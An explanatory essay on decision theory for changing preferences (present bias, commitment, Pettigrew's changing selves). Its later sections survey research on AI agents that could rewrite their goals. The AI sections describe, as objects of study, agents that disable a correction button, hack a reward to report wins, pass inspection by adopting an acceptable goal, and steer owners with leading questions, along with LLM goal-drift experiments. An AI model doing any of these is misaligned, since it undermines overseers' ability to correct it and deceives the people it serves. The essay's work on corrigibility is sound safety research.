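
At time 2 the agent will take the 10. The sophisticated agent knows this at time 1, so she compares the 6 with 5 and takes the 6. The naive agent expects to wait for the 17, so she passes up the 6, then takes the 10 at time 2. The naive agent does better by the ranking both agents had at time 0. *Strategic Attribute Learning* similarly reports that an agent who gathers information before her preferences change can benefit from being naive about the change.

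If the game goes on for long enough, what one self does can depend on what earlier selves did. *Addiction and Bright-line Rules* (Dong, 2025) applies this to a present-biased consumer of an addictive good. As in Becker and Murphy's theory, past use makes the next dose more valuable. Their addict carries out her own plan because she discounts at a constant rate, but Dong's consumer may need a bright-line rule, under which one small lapse sets off a full relapse. If today's self expects one drink to end her abstinence altogether, she has a reason to refuse it that she wouldn't have if tomorrow's self were going to abstain regardless. Dong finds that consumers with little past use can avoid excessive consumption only with such a rule, while those with heavy past use consume excessively even with one.

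### The potential addict

Strotz's consumer changes her mind because time passes. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, reviews an example by the economist Peter Hammond (1976) in which the agent's own action causes the change. A man is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. There are three possible outcomes:

- a: he takes the drug for a while and stops before it harms him.
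- b: he becomes an addict and ruins his health.
- c: he never takes it.

Before he starts, he prefers a to c and c to b. Once he has started, c is no longer available, and he prefers b to a because he is addicted.

| Chooser | What he does | Outcome | Rank at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | starts, intending to stop, and then carries on | b | worst |
| Sophisticated | sees that he would not stop, so never starts | c | middle |
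| Resolute | starts, and stops as planned | a | best |

The sophisticated chooser likes option a best but rejects it because his later self would not carry it out, so he chooses between b and c. The philosopher Edward McClennen later proposed the resolute chooser, who acts on his original evaluation even when he would later prefer something else. In the first present-bias example, a resolute agent would wait at time 1 and collect the 10. In the example with options a, b and c, a resolute agent could reach a without outside help, while a precommitting agent could reach it by, for instance, arranging for someone to cut off his supply.

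Resoluteness gives the best outcome by the original ranking, but it is hard to explain. If the man stops because he cares about keeping his resolutions, then he prefers a to b all things considered, and the example misdescribes him. If he stops although he prefers to carry on, something other than his current preferences must determine his choice. McClennen accepts this second description, which is believable for someone who has promised himself to watch only one episode of a series. But Hammond's man is certain that he will become an addict if he starts, so he can't rationally count on stopping. If he overestimates his resolve, he ends up with b, like the naive chooser.

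Hammond's analysis is the same whether the passage of time or the agent's own action causes the reversal. The cause still matters in practice, because the potential addict can prevent the change by not taking the drug, while Strotz's consumer can't prevent a change that comes with time. An agent that could edit its own utility function would have the potential addict's kind of control over every change in its preferences.

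### Keeping options open and removing temptations

Strotz thought that people would commit themselves far more often if they were sure of their future tastes and opportunities. In the earlier choice between 6 at time 1 and 10 at time 2, suppose the agent has a probability p of an emergency at time 1 that would make the 6 worth 30 to her. At time 0, staying free to choose is worth 3(1 − p) + 15p to her, and committing herself to waiting is worth 5. Commitment is therefore better only if p is below 1/6.

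Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studies people who choose a set of options now and pick one option from it later. A simple formula for the value of a menu A to such a person is

U(A) = Σ p(s) · max u_s(x)

where s ranges over the tastes she might turn out to have, p(s) is the probability of each, and the maximum is over the options x in A. Imagine that a woman has to book a restaurant for tomorrow, and there is an even chance that she will be in the mood for fish or for curry.

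| | Only fish | Only curry | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the mood for fish | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| In the mood for curry | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 9 |

She would give up as much as 3 for the restaurant that serves both. If she knew what she would want, she could judge every menu by its best dish, and the longer menu would be worth no more than the better of the short ones. Kreps proves that people choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes if they never object to extra options and also meet a consistency condition. Such people may prefer the combined menu to either of its parts.

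Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, model a diner for whom extra options can be harmful. In the morning she prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger, but she knows that she will crave the hamburger at lunchtime. They give each menu the value

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Here u measures how good each dish is when there is nothing to tempt her, and v measures how tempting it is. Both maxima are over the dishes on the menu. At lunch she chooses the dish with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the highest v on the menu minus the v of the dish she chooses.

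Let the vegetarian dish have u = 5 and v = 0, and let the hamburger have u = 2 and v = 2. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 5, and one with only the hamburger is worth 2. If both are available, she chooses the vegetarian dish, but resisting the hamburger lowers the menu's value by 2, to 3. If her craving for the hamburger is stronger, with v = 4, she eats it, and the menu is worth 2, the same as the menu with only the hamburger.

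This diner would pay to have the hamburger taken off the menu even when she knows she will resist it. Strotz's sophisticated agent would not, because removing an option she isn't going to choose makes no difference to her. An experiment could therefore test whether people will pay to remove an option they expect to resist. However, a person who pays might just be unsure whether she will resist.

The two theories also differ over welfare. In Strotz's model, taking away the hamburger helps the morning self and harms the lunchtime self. Gul and Pesendorfer assume that the diner's preferences stay the same all day, so she is clearly better off without the temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) report in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* that in finite settings their model can reproduce the behaviour that time-inconsistent models generate. A theory with fixed preferences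 can therefore account for choices that look like a change of mind, as Stigler and Becker's theory of consumption capital also does.

Gul and Pesendorfer assume that combining two menus produces one that is no better than the better of the two and no worse than the worse. Kreps's diner violates this, since she values each short menu at 6 and the combination at 9. Most real diners probably want both to keep their options open and to avoid temptation, so they would like a long menu with one or two things missing. They also have to know roughly what could be on the menu. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) considers decision trees that grow in ways the agent can't fully model beforehand, using Odysseus and the Sirens as its motivating example. Backward induction is of limited use to such an agent because it starts from the last branches of the tree, which the agent may not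 foresee.

### Giving every self a say

The person who keeps putting off saving wants a decent retirement at every point in her life, but sometimes a person's earlier and later selves share no such aim. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Aneri, who has to choose between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She now values self-direction too much to enjoy police work. But she expects that joining the police would make her value conformity more, and that police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation work would suit her now.

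Pettigrew argues that she should use her current beliefs together with a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves:

V(a) = Σ p(s) · [w₁u₁(a, s) + w₂u₂(a, s) + …]

Here p(s) is her current probability for state s; u₁, u₂ and so on are the utility functions of the selves that exist in s if she does a; and the weights w add up to 1. Each state has to specify everything that any of her selves cares about, because otherwise the answer would depend on how she divides up the possibilities.

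Suppose Aneri now values conservation work at 8 and police work at 5, but would value police work at 9 if she became a police officer. If she goes into conservation, her values stay the same. If she gives weight w to her present self and 1 − w to her future self, conservation scores 8 and police work scores 5w + 9(1 − w), so she should join the police only if w is below 0.25. Pettigrew's rule has the same form as the one in Bernheim and colleagues' theory of chosen worldviews, but his is advice, while they use theirs to explain what people do.

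The rule also works when every option leads to regret. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, could write a novel that meets her present literary standards, but writing it would raise her standards so much that she would regret it. She would also regret not writing it. Suppose her present self values writing it at 10 and not writing it at 6, and the self who has written it values it at 3. With equal weights, writing scores 6.5 and not writing scores 6, so she should write the novel even though she will regret it.

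Pettigrew, in *Choosing for changing selves I*, compares a person with changing preferences to a corporate entity made up of selves with different values. Majority voting among these selves can produce a cycle. If a past self ranks three careers x, y, z, the present self ranks them y, z, x and a future self ranks them z, x, y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. A weighted average of the selves' utilities can't produce a cycle like this, but it requires those utilities to be comparable.

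### Comparing the selves and choosing the weights

Rescaling one self's utilities doesn't change that self's preferences, but it can change the weighted average. If the police officer's utilities were ten times as large, police work would be worth 90 to her, and Aneri should join the police even if her present self had nine-tenths of the weight. Strotz saw the same difficulty, writing that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals" and that we therefore face the familiar problems of comparing utility between people.

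One remedy, which Pettigrew calls the Zero-One Rule, is to rescale every self's utilities so that the worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. This makes the numbers comparable, but it rules out someone caring more intensely about everything at twenty than at seventy. Another remedy is to find something that matters equally to the earlier and later selves. Suppose Aneri expects an extra week's holiday to matter as much to her once she joins the police as it does now. If it is worth 2 on her present scale and 20 on the later one, she should divide the later numbers by ten.

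The phrase "as much" already assumes a comparison between selves, as a sceptic can object, but people make such comparisons all the time. Pettigrew's character Giang wants to value seriousness slightly less than he does now and frivolity slightly more, and we understand him easily. Judgements like his may be too rough to settle a close decision like Aneri's, but they can rule out numbers like 90.

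Choosing the weights is harder, in my view of the arithmetic, than comparing the utilities.

Fernando, another of Pettigrew's characters, can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension payments to charity once he retires. He favours this now, but he knows that by then he will want his children to have the money.

| | Charity | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Fernando now | 10 | 4 |
| Fernando retired | 2 | 7 |

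If he always gives a weight of 0.6 to his present self and 0.4 to the other, he favors charity today, by 6.8 to 5.2, but his children at retirement, by 5.8 to 5.2. He is then as inconsistent as Strotz's consumer and has the same reason to bind himself. If he weights the two selves equally at both dates, he favors charity by 6 to 5.5 each time, so he will stand by his decision without an agreement.

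Fernando therefore stays consistent only if, after he retires, he gives weight to values he no longer holds. Giving weight to past values is hard to accept in the case of Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician but has lost the desire completely and is now committed to studying physics. When friends invite her to join a band, it seems odd to weigh her old ambition against her new one. But if past selves have no weight, Fernando will give the money to his children as soon as he is free to.

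Someone could also exploit Fernando's inconsistency. If the money went to his children by default, he would pay a small fee now to redirect it to charity and another at retirement to change it back, losing both fees for no change in the outcome. Pettigrew argues that being exploitable in this way doesn't make a person irrational. If he is right, Fernando can favour his present self at each date, but he can't then expect his later self to keep to his plans. Strotz suggested trusting people's decisions about their future as long as none of the dates involved is close. This works for present bias, because distance removes the distortion, but Fernando's later concern for his children isn't a distortion.

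### Transformative experiences

To use Pettigrew's rule, a person needs some idea of what her future selves will value. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that she can't know this for some of life's biggest decisions. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what a person values, and epistemically transformative if nobody can know what it is like without having had it. Becoming a parent may be both. If it is, a woman who has never had a child can't work out how much she would value being a parent, so she has no number to put into the formula.

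A natural reply is to treat the unknown value as another uncertainty. She might think there is a 60% chance that parenthood will be worth 12 to her and a 40% chance that it will be worth 2, which gives an expected value of 8 for her future self. If remaining childless is worth 7, she can compare the two without knowing what parenthood feels like. Her evidence can come from other people. Pettigrew, who spent years deciding whether to adopt, had seen some friends become parents and come to value time with their child above time with their friends.

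Paul objects that someone who decides this way lets statistics about strangers replace her own view of her future, and so does not choose authentically. She suggests that a person can instead choose parenthood to discover what it is like and who she will become, or decline it because she doesn't want to find out. Her objection has some force, since most people want a decision about children to be their own in a way that a decision about medical treatment need not be. But a person who consults other parents still has to decide on her own how much weight to give her present self. The wish for discovery is also a poor guide on its own, because it gives her no way to tell a transformation she would welcome from one she would hate.

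A further difficulty is that when people report on an experience they have been through, they judge it by the values it gave them. In Pettigrew's most troubling case, Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad that she didn't wait. Hardly anyone would consider this a good reason to conceive now, but a rule that gave nearly all the weight to her future self would treat it as one. As Pettigrew recounts, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised a similar worry in 2019 about nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. If a nudge leads someone into a transformative experience, she may approve of it afterwards only because the experience changed her values.

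## Would an agent that could rewrite its own goal do so?

A program that can edit its own code has more control over its preferences than Hammond's potential addict, because it can also choose its future preferences. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to leave its goal alone. An agent is more likely to reach a goal if its future versions keep working towards it, so changing the goal usually makes the agent less likely to reach it. Researchers call this tendency goal preservation. An agent can have it without being attached to the goal itself. A chess program would protect its goal of winning just as it protects its queen, because losing either one makes a win less likely.

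Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that it holds for only one of three natural ways to build an agent.

### An agent that picks its next utility function

In their model, the agent has a utility function u_t at each step t, which gives the history so far a score between 0 and 1. Its action has two parts:

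a_t = (world action, u_{t+1})

The first part of each action affects the world, and the second is the utility function the agent will use to choose its next action. An agent that picks u_{t+1} = u_t keeps its current goal. Everitt and colleagues make self-modification as easy as possible, so the agent can switch to any available utility function at any step without penalty. Because each step scores at most 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

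Whether the agent rewrites its goal depends on how it calculates the value of an action. Let h′ be the history after the action and the world's response to it. Let V_t(h′; π) be the value, measured by u_t, of everything that follows if the agent acts on policy π from then on.

- A hedonistic agent maximises E[u_{t+1}(h′) + γV(h′)]. Each outcome gets its score from the utility function that the agent will have by then.
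- An ignorant agent maximises E[u_t(h′) + γV_t(h′; current policy)]. It uses its present utility function throughout, and it assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it has done to itself.
- A realistic agent maximises E[u_t(h′) + γV_t(h′; next policy)]. It also uses its present utility function throughout, but it predicts how its modified self will act.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types its moves and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each one. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every history a score of 1. Suppose an agent earns an average of 0.5 per move if it tries to win and 0.1 if it is indifferent between moves. With γ = 0.9, the agent evaluates its two options as follows.

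| Agent | Keep the goal | Adopt "everything scores 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent expects a score of 1 at every step, which adds up to 10, so it types the command. The realistic agent expects to make one more good move, worth 0.5, and then to play carelessly for 0.1 per move, which adds 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The total is only 1.4, so it declines. The ignorant agent expects to play well either way and has no preference. If it types the command, it will earn the same 1.4 from chess that the realistic agent predicted.

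The ignorant and realistic agents correspond to the naive and sophisticated planners of the previous section. The hedonistic agent is like a person who chooses her future values without giving any weight to her present ones.

### What the theorems say

Theorem 14 in the paper extends this result beyond chess. A policy of always adopting the goal "everything scores 1" is optimal for any hedonistic agent in any environment, because it scores 1 at every step and no policy can score more. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts how its modified self will behave. After the switch, the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another, except perhaps actions that keep it running and stop anyone from restoring its old goal.

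By Theorem 15, an ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in their self-modification at one step, so it has no reason to seek or avoid changes to itself. Everitt and colleagues count physical damage as self-modification, and their examples include a Mars rover that runs into a rock and breaks its computer. An ignorant rover would take into account the time lost in the collision, but not the bad decisions its broken computer would make afterwards.

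Theorem 16 formalizes Omohundro's claim. If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal under u₁, then every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions under u₁. For example, an optimal chess agent would reject a successor that plays perfectly except after one particular reply from its opponent. The agent gives every possible reply some probability, so the successor's expected value is strictly lower than that of its present policy. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

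Theorem 16 permits changes that do no harm. A realistic agent may rewrite its code to run faster, or even adopt a different utility function if that leads to equally good actions. An earlier result by Bill Hibbard showed only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, which is also true of ignorant agents. Theorem 16 is stronger because it covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties at random. It also doesn't require a penalty for self-modification, and such a penalty would be hard to write without also forbidding useful changes.

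The theorem doesn't rule out a successor with terrible plans for situations that it will never reach. It also doesn't rule out that the chess agent leaves its utility function alone and hacks the chess program to report a win after every move. Since u₁ is the reported reward, this would earn the agent the full 10.

A further condition is that the world can't react to the modification itself, but real environments often could. Suppose the organisers of a tournament inspect the programs and will disqualify, after the next move, any that aims to win at all costs. A program with that goal would get a value of only 0.5 by keeping it. If it switched to the goal of winning fairly and then earned 0.4 per move by its original standard, it would get 0.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.1. A realistic agent would therefore change its goal. It keeps a goal only when doing so serves that goal, as Omohundro's argument implies.

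### Small mistakes

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if it only comes close. They call an agent an ε-optimiser if the expected value of its choice is at most ε below the best available. They prove that if it starts out as one and can modify itself, its expected loss of future value at step t, compared with keeping its original policy, can be as large as

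min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

and that this bound is nearly exact, to within a factor of γ. The reason is discounting. From the first step, a loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1)δ. An agent that tolerates errors of up to ε today will therefore tolerate much larger ones later, including a successor that plays badly from some distant date. When that date comes, the loss is no longer distant, but the agent that would have minded has already gone.

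With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the possible loss is 0.1 at the first step and about 1 at step 23. By step 45 it has reached 10, the most the agent can lose. Agents that discount more heavily can deteriorate faster. With γ = 0.5, the possible loss reaches its maximum of 2 at step 6.

Errors of knowledge are less dangerous. Tětek and colleagues show that a perfect optimiser whose utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it runs. This limit is 0.2 when ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. The agent keeps choosing what is best according to its nearly correct utility function, so it never picks a successor that it considers worse. The same is true of an agent with slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, but its limit is higher, about 1.65 for the same numbers.

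These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would deteriorate this badly. Their model also has no operators who could step in and repair the agent. The loss matters only to someone who gives the later steps more weight than the agent's discount factor does, such as a designer who added discounting just to make the calculations manageable. That designer can't assume that a nearly rational agent will keep its goal nearly intact.

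### The timing problem

Omohundro's argument is part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different ultimate goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that goal preservation is not one of these intermediate goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing those ends for good reasons. The thesis is supposed to rely only on means-rationality, but they argue that an agent does not, by dropping a goal, fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

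Suppose a robot has the goal of watering a plant on Tuesday, but it deletes that goal on Monday night and doesn't water the plant on Tuesday. The robot fails to water the plant only after it no longer has the goal. If means-rationality forbids only failing at a goal that one has at the time, the robot is never irrational.

The natural reply is that the robot made its mistake on Monday, when it still had the goal and could foresee that deleting it would leave the plant dry. Keeping the goal was a means to getting the plant watered, as filling the watering can would have been. A realistic agent reasons this way because it uses its present utility function to judge a future in which it will have a different one.

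A defender of the timing problem can answer that the goal is a special kind of means. Emptying the can on Monday would set the robot up to fail at something it will still be trying to do on Tuesday, whereas deleting the goal would not, because the robot would no longer be trying to do it.

Much of this disagreement comes down to what the robot's goal is. We can write it in at least two ways:

| What the robot wants on Monday | Keep the goal | Delete the goal |
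|---|---|---|
| The plant gets water on Tuesday | 1 | 0 |
| On Tuesday, the robot does not fail at any goal it then has | 1 | 1 |

A robot with the first goal has a reason to keep it, and a robot with the second doesn't. So the reply succeeds for goals about how the world turns out, which are the kind Omohundro had in mind. A robot that is content to let the plant die as long as the robot has stopped caring by then doesn't seem to want the plant watered in the ordinary sense. But Southan and colleagues are right that we can't infer which kind of goal an agent has from means-rationality alone. We can't infer it from Theorem 16 either, because the theorem describes what a realistic agent does, and whether a particular machine is a realistic agent depends on how people built or trained it.

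### Learning a goal instead of changing it

An agent that protects its utility function can still find out what it ought to be doing. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that is uncertain which of several candidate utility functions is the right one. It chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ P(h | a) · Σ P(u_i | h) · u_i(h)

where the first sum is over the histories h that might follow action a, and the second is over the candidates u_i. The agent uses the evidence in each history to judge how likely each candidate is to be correct, and it scores the history by the average.

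Suppose a household robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want tea or coffee. It scores 1 for serving the right drink and 0 for the wrong one, and asking first lowers its score by 0.1. It expects 0.5 if it guesses and 0.9 if it asks, so it asks. After hearing the answer, it has a new goal in the everyday sense, such as making tea. The robot has updated its belief about which drink is right, but its scoring rule hasn't changed.

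Designers can also go wrong by giving a robot the utility function "serve tea" and installing a procedure that overwrites it with "serve coffee" if the owner asks for coffee. The procedure works as long as the robot can't interfere with its own programming. But a realistic robot judges the overwriting by its present function, which gives coffee no value, so it has a reason to disable the procedure. Everitt and colleagues say that such an agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. They expect the same trouble with exploration, which means trying apparently inferior actions to learn about the world, because a realistic agent may remove a rule that makes it explore.

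Dewey's agent also has a weakness, because its actions can affect the evidence about its goal. Suppose that a robot's owner is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The robot makes good tea, worth 1 to an owner who wants tea, but bad coffee, worth only 0.4 to one who wants coffee. If it asks a neutral question, it expects to score 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Suppose it instead asks, "You'd like tea, wouldn't you?" Everyone who wants tea says yes, and so do 80% of those who want coffee, out of politeness. If the robot treats every yes as proof that the owner wants tea, it expects to conclude "tea" 90% of the time and to score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94. The leading question scores higher by the robot's own calculation because it makes the robot more likely to adopt the goal that is easier to achieve.

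In their 2020 paper *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Stuart Armstrong and his co-authors call a learning process unriggable if no policy can change what the agent expects to learn on average. In the example, the average probability of tea would have to be 0.5 whatever the robot asks. The rule above breaks this condition because the leading question raises the average to 0.9.

A stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning that the agent learns about a fact of the environment that its actions can't alter. The robot could treat the owner's taste as such a fact and take into account how people answer leading questions. A yes would then raise the probability of tea only to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, while a no would lower it to 0. The average is 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.5, so the robot can't gain by steering. It would expect to score only 0.54 after the leading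 question, because it would learn so little from the answer, so it would ask the neutral one.

Armstrong and his co-authors prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds if the agent considers a rich enough range of possible environments. Suppose the robot could toss a coin and record the result as the owner's taste. The average would still be 0.5, so the process would be unriggable, but it would be influenceable because the robot would be making up the answer. The robot would prefer the coin if asking the owner took any effort.

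A riggable process can lead an agent to choose a plan that is worse under every candidate goal. For example, plan X might score 0.8 for tea and 0 for coffee, and lead the robot to conclude that tea is right. Plan Y might score 0.9 for tea and 0.1 for coffee, and lead it to conclude that coffee is right. The robot scores each plan by the drink that plan would lead it to conclude is right, so it compares 0.8 with 0.1 and picks X, although Y is better whichever drink the owner wants.

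The condition of being uninfluenceable is hard to meet when an agent is learning what someone wants, because it requires a fact that stays fixed while the agent investigates. But a robot that serves tea every morning may eventually give its owner a taste for it.

### Correction and indifference

Designers who discover that they gave an agent the wrong utility function will want to replace that function. A realistic agent judges the replacement as it would any other change of goal, by its current utility function. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it doesn't resist such corrections.

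Suppose a button replaces an agent's goal u₁ with u₂. By the standards of u₁, the future is worth 10 if nobody presses the button and 2 if somebody does, because an agent with the new goal will do little that u₁ counts as good. If the chance of a press is 0.5, the agent expects 6. Disabling the button would reduce the 10 to 9 but remove the risk of a press, so the agent disables it, even if it doesn't dislike its designers or want to survive. It refuses the correction by the same calculation that makes it refuse a goal under which everything scores 1.

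Utility indifference, an idea that Armstrong developed, removes the incentive by compensating the agent. Its total utility becomes

- u₁, if nobody presses the button
- u₂ + c, if somebody does

where c is the agent's expected u₁ without a press minus its expected u₂ after one. If it expects 10 from u₁ without a press and 6 from u₂ after one, then c is 4, and the agent expects 10 in both cases. Disabling the button for 1 would now lower its total to 9, so it leaves the button alone.

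An indifferent agent doesn't care whether the button works. If the wire to the button frays and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 0.1, the agent won't repair it. If it writes a helper program, and including a button would lower its utility by 0.1, it leaves the button out. It also won't prepare for being corrected. Suppose that by giving up 0.5 now, it could make the future after a press better by 3 according to u₂. The compensation c would fall by 3 and cancel the improvement, leaving the agent 0.5 worse off. If c is set too low, the agent again has a reason to prevent a press, and if c is too high, it has a reason to provoke one. For example, if c is 5 instead of 4, the agent gains 1 from a press.

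Uncertainty about its goal can also lead an agent to accept correction. An agent that learns its goal as Dewey proposed could treat its designers' attempt to correct it as evidence that it has misunderstood them. But this works only while the agent thinks it could be wrong, and only if its learning rule interprets the correction as the designers intended.

### Goals in trained agents

Researchers have recently begun to measure how the goals of trained agents persist and change. None of these experiments lets an agent choose its next utility function, so they can't confirm or refute the theorems, but they do show how goals change in agents whose designers never wrote down a u₁.

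Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small neural networks to move through mazes to an object with a particular colour and shape. Some had one stage of training, while others had a second stage with a different goal object. Brown and Young then put each of the 108 agents in new mazes that contained two objects, using 276 pairs of objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

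The agents' choices in these unfamiliar mazes were largely consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, assuming that the agent chose between objects according to a Boltzmann policy. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for about 90% of held-out pairs. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage, even if the second goal lacked them, so the agents weren't simply pursuing the last goal they had been trained on.

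Brown and Young explain this with a model in which training raises the values of the goal's features just far enough for the agent to pursue the goal reliably. In a simplified version, the values of an object's colour and shape have to add up to 4, and training makes up any shortfall by raising both values equally.

| | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on a red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
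| After further training on a black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |

At the start of the second stage, the black cross is already worth 2 because of its shape, so black and cross gain only 1 each. Nothing in that stage lowers the value of red. If the agent must then choose between a red ring and a black ring, it tends to choose the red one, even though its latest training rewarded black. Brown and Young found all three effects in their agents: old values persisted, shared features grew stronger, and those shared features limited the learning of new ones.

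The old values survived because nothing in the second stage pushed against them. The agents were not preserving their goals, since they had no way to foresee or resist the changes the training algorithm made to them. It is unclear how far the results extend beyond these mazes, because Brown and Young used one type of network and trained each agent only once.

Other researchers study goal drift, in which a language model working as an agent gradually departs from the goal in its instructions. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. They then sent it news stories and stakeholder emails favouring the other goal, but never an order to change its goal. A model that put 80% of its budget into stocks that suited its assigned goal without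 this pressure, and 60% with it, had a drift score of 0.2.

All four models drifted to some extent. When the instructions only stated that the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling a model that this was its "one and only goal" reduced the drift considerably. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then stuck to its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Arike and colleagues also found signs that models increasingly copy patterns in their own records as those records grow.

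*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models showed almost no drift over 30 steps under the same kind of pressure. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, several continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments. Some models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited.

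In another experiment, Menon and colleagues let a model pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote its instructions to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude that reasons before it answers usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. A realistic agent with a goal of profit would also have kept pursuing it, but so would a model that hadn't noticed the new instructions. Menon and colleagues can't tell whether the models that kept pursuing profit missed the change or disregarded it.

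This kind of drift is more relevant to Theorem 15 than to Theorem 16. A model that fills its record with bad trades makes further bad trades more likely, and nothing suggests that it considers this effect when it trades. To test for goal preservation, researchers would have to tell an agent that a certain action will change its goal, then vary how much the change would harm its current goal. A realistic agent would accept harmless changes, refuse harmful ones, and give up more to avoid those that do more harm.

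Such a test would also need a clear standard for when a goal has changed, which u₁ provides in the theorems. A goal stated in ordinary language is open to interpretation, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that evaluators still have no general criterion for goal drift. An agent that reorders its tasks because of new intelligence is adapting, but it can take the same actions as one that has drifted by optimising for a mistaken reading of its orders.

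## How can rewards be designed for an agent whose goals must change as it acts?

A single order often contains several goals. To bring someone coffee, a robot has to get to the kitchen, fill a cup and find the right office, and each of these goals matters only until the robot reaches it. Because the person who gave the order wants the same thing throughout, designers often keep one fixed reward for the task and add temporary rewards for the goals within it. Sometimes they want the priorities to change too, so that a robot gives charging more weight as its battery runs low. In both cases, the agent may pursue the temporary reward at the expense of the task.

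### Managers and workers

Suppose a building has an office, a hall and a kitchen in a row. A robot moves one place per step, picks up coffee whenever it enters the kitchen, and earns a reward of 1 for entering the office with coffee, which ends the task. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

One way to divide the task is to give the robot options, which are small programs that run for several steps. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define an option by three things:

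- an initiation set, which contains the states where the option can start
- an inner policy, which chooses actions while the option runs
- a stopping condition β(s), which gives the probability that the option ends in state s

The option "get coffee" can start wherever the robot has no coffee. Its inner policy heads for the kitchen, and it stops once the robot has a cup. A higher-level policy then chooses among options as an ordinary policy chooses among actions. If option o runs for k steps and ends in state s′, its value is

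Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1)r_k + γ^k · max Q(s′, o′)]

From the kitchen, the option "deliver" takes two steps and earns a reward of 1 on the second, so it is worth 0.9. From the hall, "get coffee" takes one step and earns no reward itself, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

A designer who expects many goals can train one lower-level policy that takes the goal g as an input. Its goal-conditioned value function V(s, g) gives the value of being in state s while pursuing g. If the robot earns 1 for reaching its current goal, V(office, hall) is 1 and V(office, kitchen) is 0.9, because the kitchen is a step further away. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which a manager picks subgoals and receives the task reward, while a worker receives a separate pseudo-reward for progress towards the current subgoal.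 The worker's goal changes with every new instruction, but since g is one of the worker's inputs, this is another case of state augmentation.

The two levels are hard to train together because the manager's transition probabilities P(s, g, s′) change whenever the worker learns something. Setting a goal is an action for the manager, and its outcome depends on how well the worker carries it out. Suppose that delivering coffee is worth 1 and delivering mail is worth 0.5. Early in training, the worker succeeds with coffee 20% of the time and with mail 60% of the time, so the manager rightly learns to ask for mail, which has an expected reward of 0.3, compared with 0.2 for coffee. With enough practice, the worker could succeed at both 90% of the time, and coffee would then be better, with an expected reward of 0.9 compared with 0.45 for mail. But the manager's estimates are based on the worker's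 earlier performance, and if the manager always asks for mail, the worker gets no practice with coffee.

Qian and colleagues train the worker first. They keep only the lower-level policies that complete their subgoals well enough, then train the manager on top of these. This stops the manager's problem from shifting, but the worker can't adjust to what the manager turns out to need.

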